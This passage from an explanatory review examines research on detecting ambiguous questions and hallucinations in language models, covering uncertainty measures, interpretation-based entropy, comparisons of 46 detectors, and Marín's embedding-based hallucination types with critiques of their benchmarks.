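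Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to detect ambiguous questions directly. They used AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions, many of which have several plausible answers. For example, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could mean dyslexia or an anagram. Measures of variation in Llama 3.1 8B's answers detected ambiguity with an AUROC of only about 0.54, while using its hidden states gave 0.71 to 0.73. Someone who can only resample the model's answers therefore misses most of the detectable evidence that a question is ambiguous.

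### Asking for interpretations

An outsider can do more than repeat the question. One approach asks a model to list the possible meanings of a question *x*, then asks for an answer *Y* under each clarification *c*. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that the clarifications remove:

$$\text{ambiguity} = H(Y \mid x) - \sum_c p(c \mid x)\,H(Y \mid x,c)$$

This seems to be the right calculation, but the answers still depend on what the model knows. In the table, a user asks when "the museum" opened, and the phrase is equally likely to mean Tarnley or Fellgate.

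| The model | Answers for Tarnley | Answers for Fellgate | Entropy before | Entropy after | Estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has both dates | 1924 | 1911 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Guesses between the two dates | 1924 or 1911 | 1924 or 1911 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always gives Fellgate's date | 1911 | 1911 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The question is equally ambiguous in every row. In the last row, the method reports neither the ambiguity nor the model's ignorance, although the model gets Tarnley's date wrong even after the clarification.

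*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving out the answers. The method groups the clarifications by meaning and computes the entropy of those groups, weighted by how plausible each meaning is. This entropy would be 0.69 in all three rows. Across three benchmarks and up to three models, the method detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best answer-based method. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

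The improvement is small and 0.63 is a weak result, but there is other evidence that answers contaminate the estimate. The researchers kept the questions and clarifications fixed and changed only the answering model. On AmbigQA, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered one method's AUROC by up to 4.2 points, although the questions were just as ambiguous.

Even with the answers left out, the result still depends partly on what the model knows. A model that has never come across the Fellgate Museum won't list it as a possible meaning. A question can also have several meanings with the same answer. The "tallest building in the world" could be measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the same building may be tallest by both measures. Nahum and colleagues count this as ambiguity because the difference could matter later in a conversation. It doesn't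 matter to a user who only wants the name, so in that case the answer-based method correctly treats the question as unambiguous.

### Comparing 46 detectors

If different detectors worked best on different kinds of error, the pattern of their scores might help identify the kind of error. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty measures on four tasks: staying faithful to a supplied text, answering short questions, writing long factual answers, and declining questions about things that don't exist. They tested Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. They used these old, small models because the faithfulness data has human labels only for particular responses.

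The best measures changed with the task. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks for the same model, so two measures kept their order on a new task only about 55% of the time. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, τ was 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short ones, but 0.34 for faithfulness and 0.30 for nonexistent things.

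This is discouraging for anyone who wants a universal detector. Like Hajji and colleagues' attention study, the comparison doesn't test whether the measures can distinguish between causes.

Simple properties of the text can also detect hallucinations better than sophisticated measures. For Llama 2 13B on the faithfulness task, response length was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.75. The share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, although length was nearly useless as a detector within each fifth. The share probably rose because a longer response has more opportunities for error.

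For people who can see only a model's sampled answers, Agnimo's team suggest measures of how strongly those answers contradict each other. These measures did reasonably well on short and long factual answers, but worse on tests of faithfulness and questions about nonexistent things.

### Marín's three types

Marín asks what can be learned from a single answer, without resampling. His method uses a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers. After scaling to the same length, each list is a point on a sphere, and the angle θ between two points measures how different the texts are. He defines three types of hallucination:

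- **Type I, unfaithfulness:** the answer stays closer to the question than to the supplied document.
- **Type II, confabulation:** the answer falls outside the region of plausible answers to the question, for example because it invents an institution or a mechanism.
- **Type III, factual error within the frame:** the answer falls inside that region but states something false.

For Type I, he proposes the Semantic Grounding Index, where *r* is the response, *q* the question and *c* the supplied context:

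$$SGI = \frac{\theta(r,q)}{\theta(r,c)}$$

An answer 50° from the question and 40° from the document scores 1.25, which suggests it draws on the document. With the angles reversed, it scores 0.8, which suggests it does not. On 10,000 examples from HaluEval, correct answers averaged 1.18 and false ones 0.91. The mean AUROC across five encoders was 0.805.

That is decent separation, but HaluEval doesn't label which false answers ignored the document. A simpler measure, the similarity between question and answer, reached 0.941 on the same examples without using the document. Marín argues that his ratio is still useful because it explains what went wrong. To support that, he would need answers that someone has checked to see whether the model used the document. A proper refusal, such as "The leaflet doesn't say when the Tarnley Museum opened", might also score below 1 because it repeats most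 of the question.

For Type II, he takes many verified pairs of questions and answers and finds the average direction from question to answer, μ̂. The Directional Grounding Index is

$$\Gamma = \hat{\delta}(q,r)\cdot\hat{\mu}$$

where δ̂ is the direction from the new question to its answer. A value of 1 means that the answer lies in exactly the usual direction, and lower values are more suspicious.

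On ExpertQA, where specialists marked inaccurate claims, Γ had an AUROC of about 0.70. An entailment classifier, which judges whether one text follows from another, scored 0.45. Γ did worse than the classifier on a set of GPT-3 biographies. Marín attributes this to a mix of Type II and Type III errors in the biographies, but nobody labeled those errors by type. The definitions are also partly circular. An error is Type II if its embedding lies outside the plausible region and Type III if it lies inside, so it isn't surprising that embeddings are better at detecting Type II.

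### False answers written to order

To get more realistic errors than HaluEval's, Marín had a person answer 212 questions from memory, without knowing the answers. The questions cover nine subjects, including medicine, finance and programming. Each false answer differs in length from a correct one by at most 20%. He measured how often the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one was; guessing would score 50%. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote false answers to the same questions.

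| Sentence encoder | Written by a person (%) | Written by Claude (%) | HaluEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 69.3 | 72.6 | 95.4 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.3 | 75.9 | 97.2 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 71.7 | 73.1 | 96.6 |
| gte-small | 69.3 | 73.6 | 88.4 |

The high detection scores on HaluEval seem specific to that set, whose false answers are often very unlike the correct ones. In two of the encoders, the average similarity between false and correct answers was only 0.10 to 0.11, compared with 0.72 to 0.89 for the other two sets. Marín concludes instead that the detectors are probably picking up traces of the instruction to write something false. The middle column doesn't support this, because Claude also wrote its false answers on request, and they were about as hard to detect as the person's. Marín is still right to warn that a score of 95% on HaluEval is weak evidence that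 a detector will catch other errors.

One English-speaking non-expert wrote all 212 human answers, so the results may partly reflect that person's way of bluffing. Detection was 88% on subjects where the writer tended to invent a mechanism, such as describing the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct protein folding, but only 57% on subjects with a fixed form, such as explaining a database command. A bigger limitation is that none of the three sets contains errors that a model made while trying to answer correctly.

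These percentages also come from comparing a false answer with the correct one. A user who has only one answer can't make that comparison.

### Right vocabulary, wrong fact

Sentence encoders are trained on pairs of related texts and learn to place them close together. Relatedness depends mostly on shared topics and wording, not on truth. "The Tarnley Museum opened in 1911" and "The Tarnley Museum opened in 1924" have the same subject, grammar and kind of answer, so they end up close together. In Marín's example, "Sydney" fits a question about the capital of Australia as well as "Canberra" does.

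He tested this on TruthfulQA, which pairs each of 817 questions with a true answer and a common misconception. Γ scored 0.535, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The entailment classifier scored 0.311, so it tended to rate the misconceptions above the true answers.

A classifier trained directly on the embeddings did reach 0.731. Marín attributes this to style, because TruthfulQA's true answers are longer and more cautious. That is plausible, but he doesn't repeat the test with answers matched for style. He also acknowledges that nobody has proved such errors are inseparable for every encoder.

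His three types describe where an answer lies. Different causes can put an answer in the same place, so the types do not map one to one onto weak context, misrouting and coverage gaps.

| Marín's type | Museum example | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | The user attaches a leaflet, and the answer uses nothing from it | Misrouting if the leaflet gives the date; possibly a coverage gap if it doesn't |
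| Type II | The answer describes an invented institute that founded Tarnley | Coverage gap, or misrouting if the model has stored the real founder |
| Type III | "The museum opened in 1911" | Any of the three |

Marín's types don't include a separate one for weak context. If the user never named a museum, the position of the answer "The museum opened in 1911" gives no sign of a problem. The numbering also differs from Korun's, whose Type 3 is a coverage gap, while Marín's Type III includes any false answer that sounds right.
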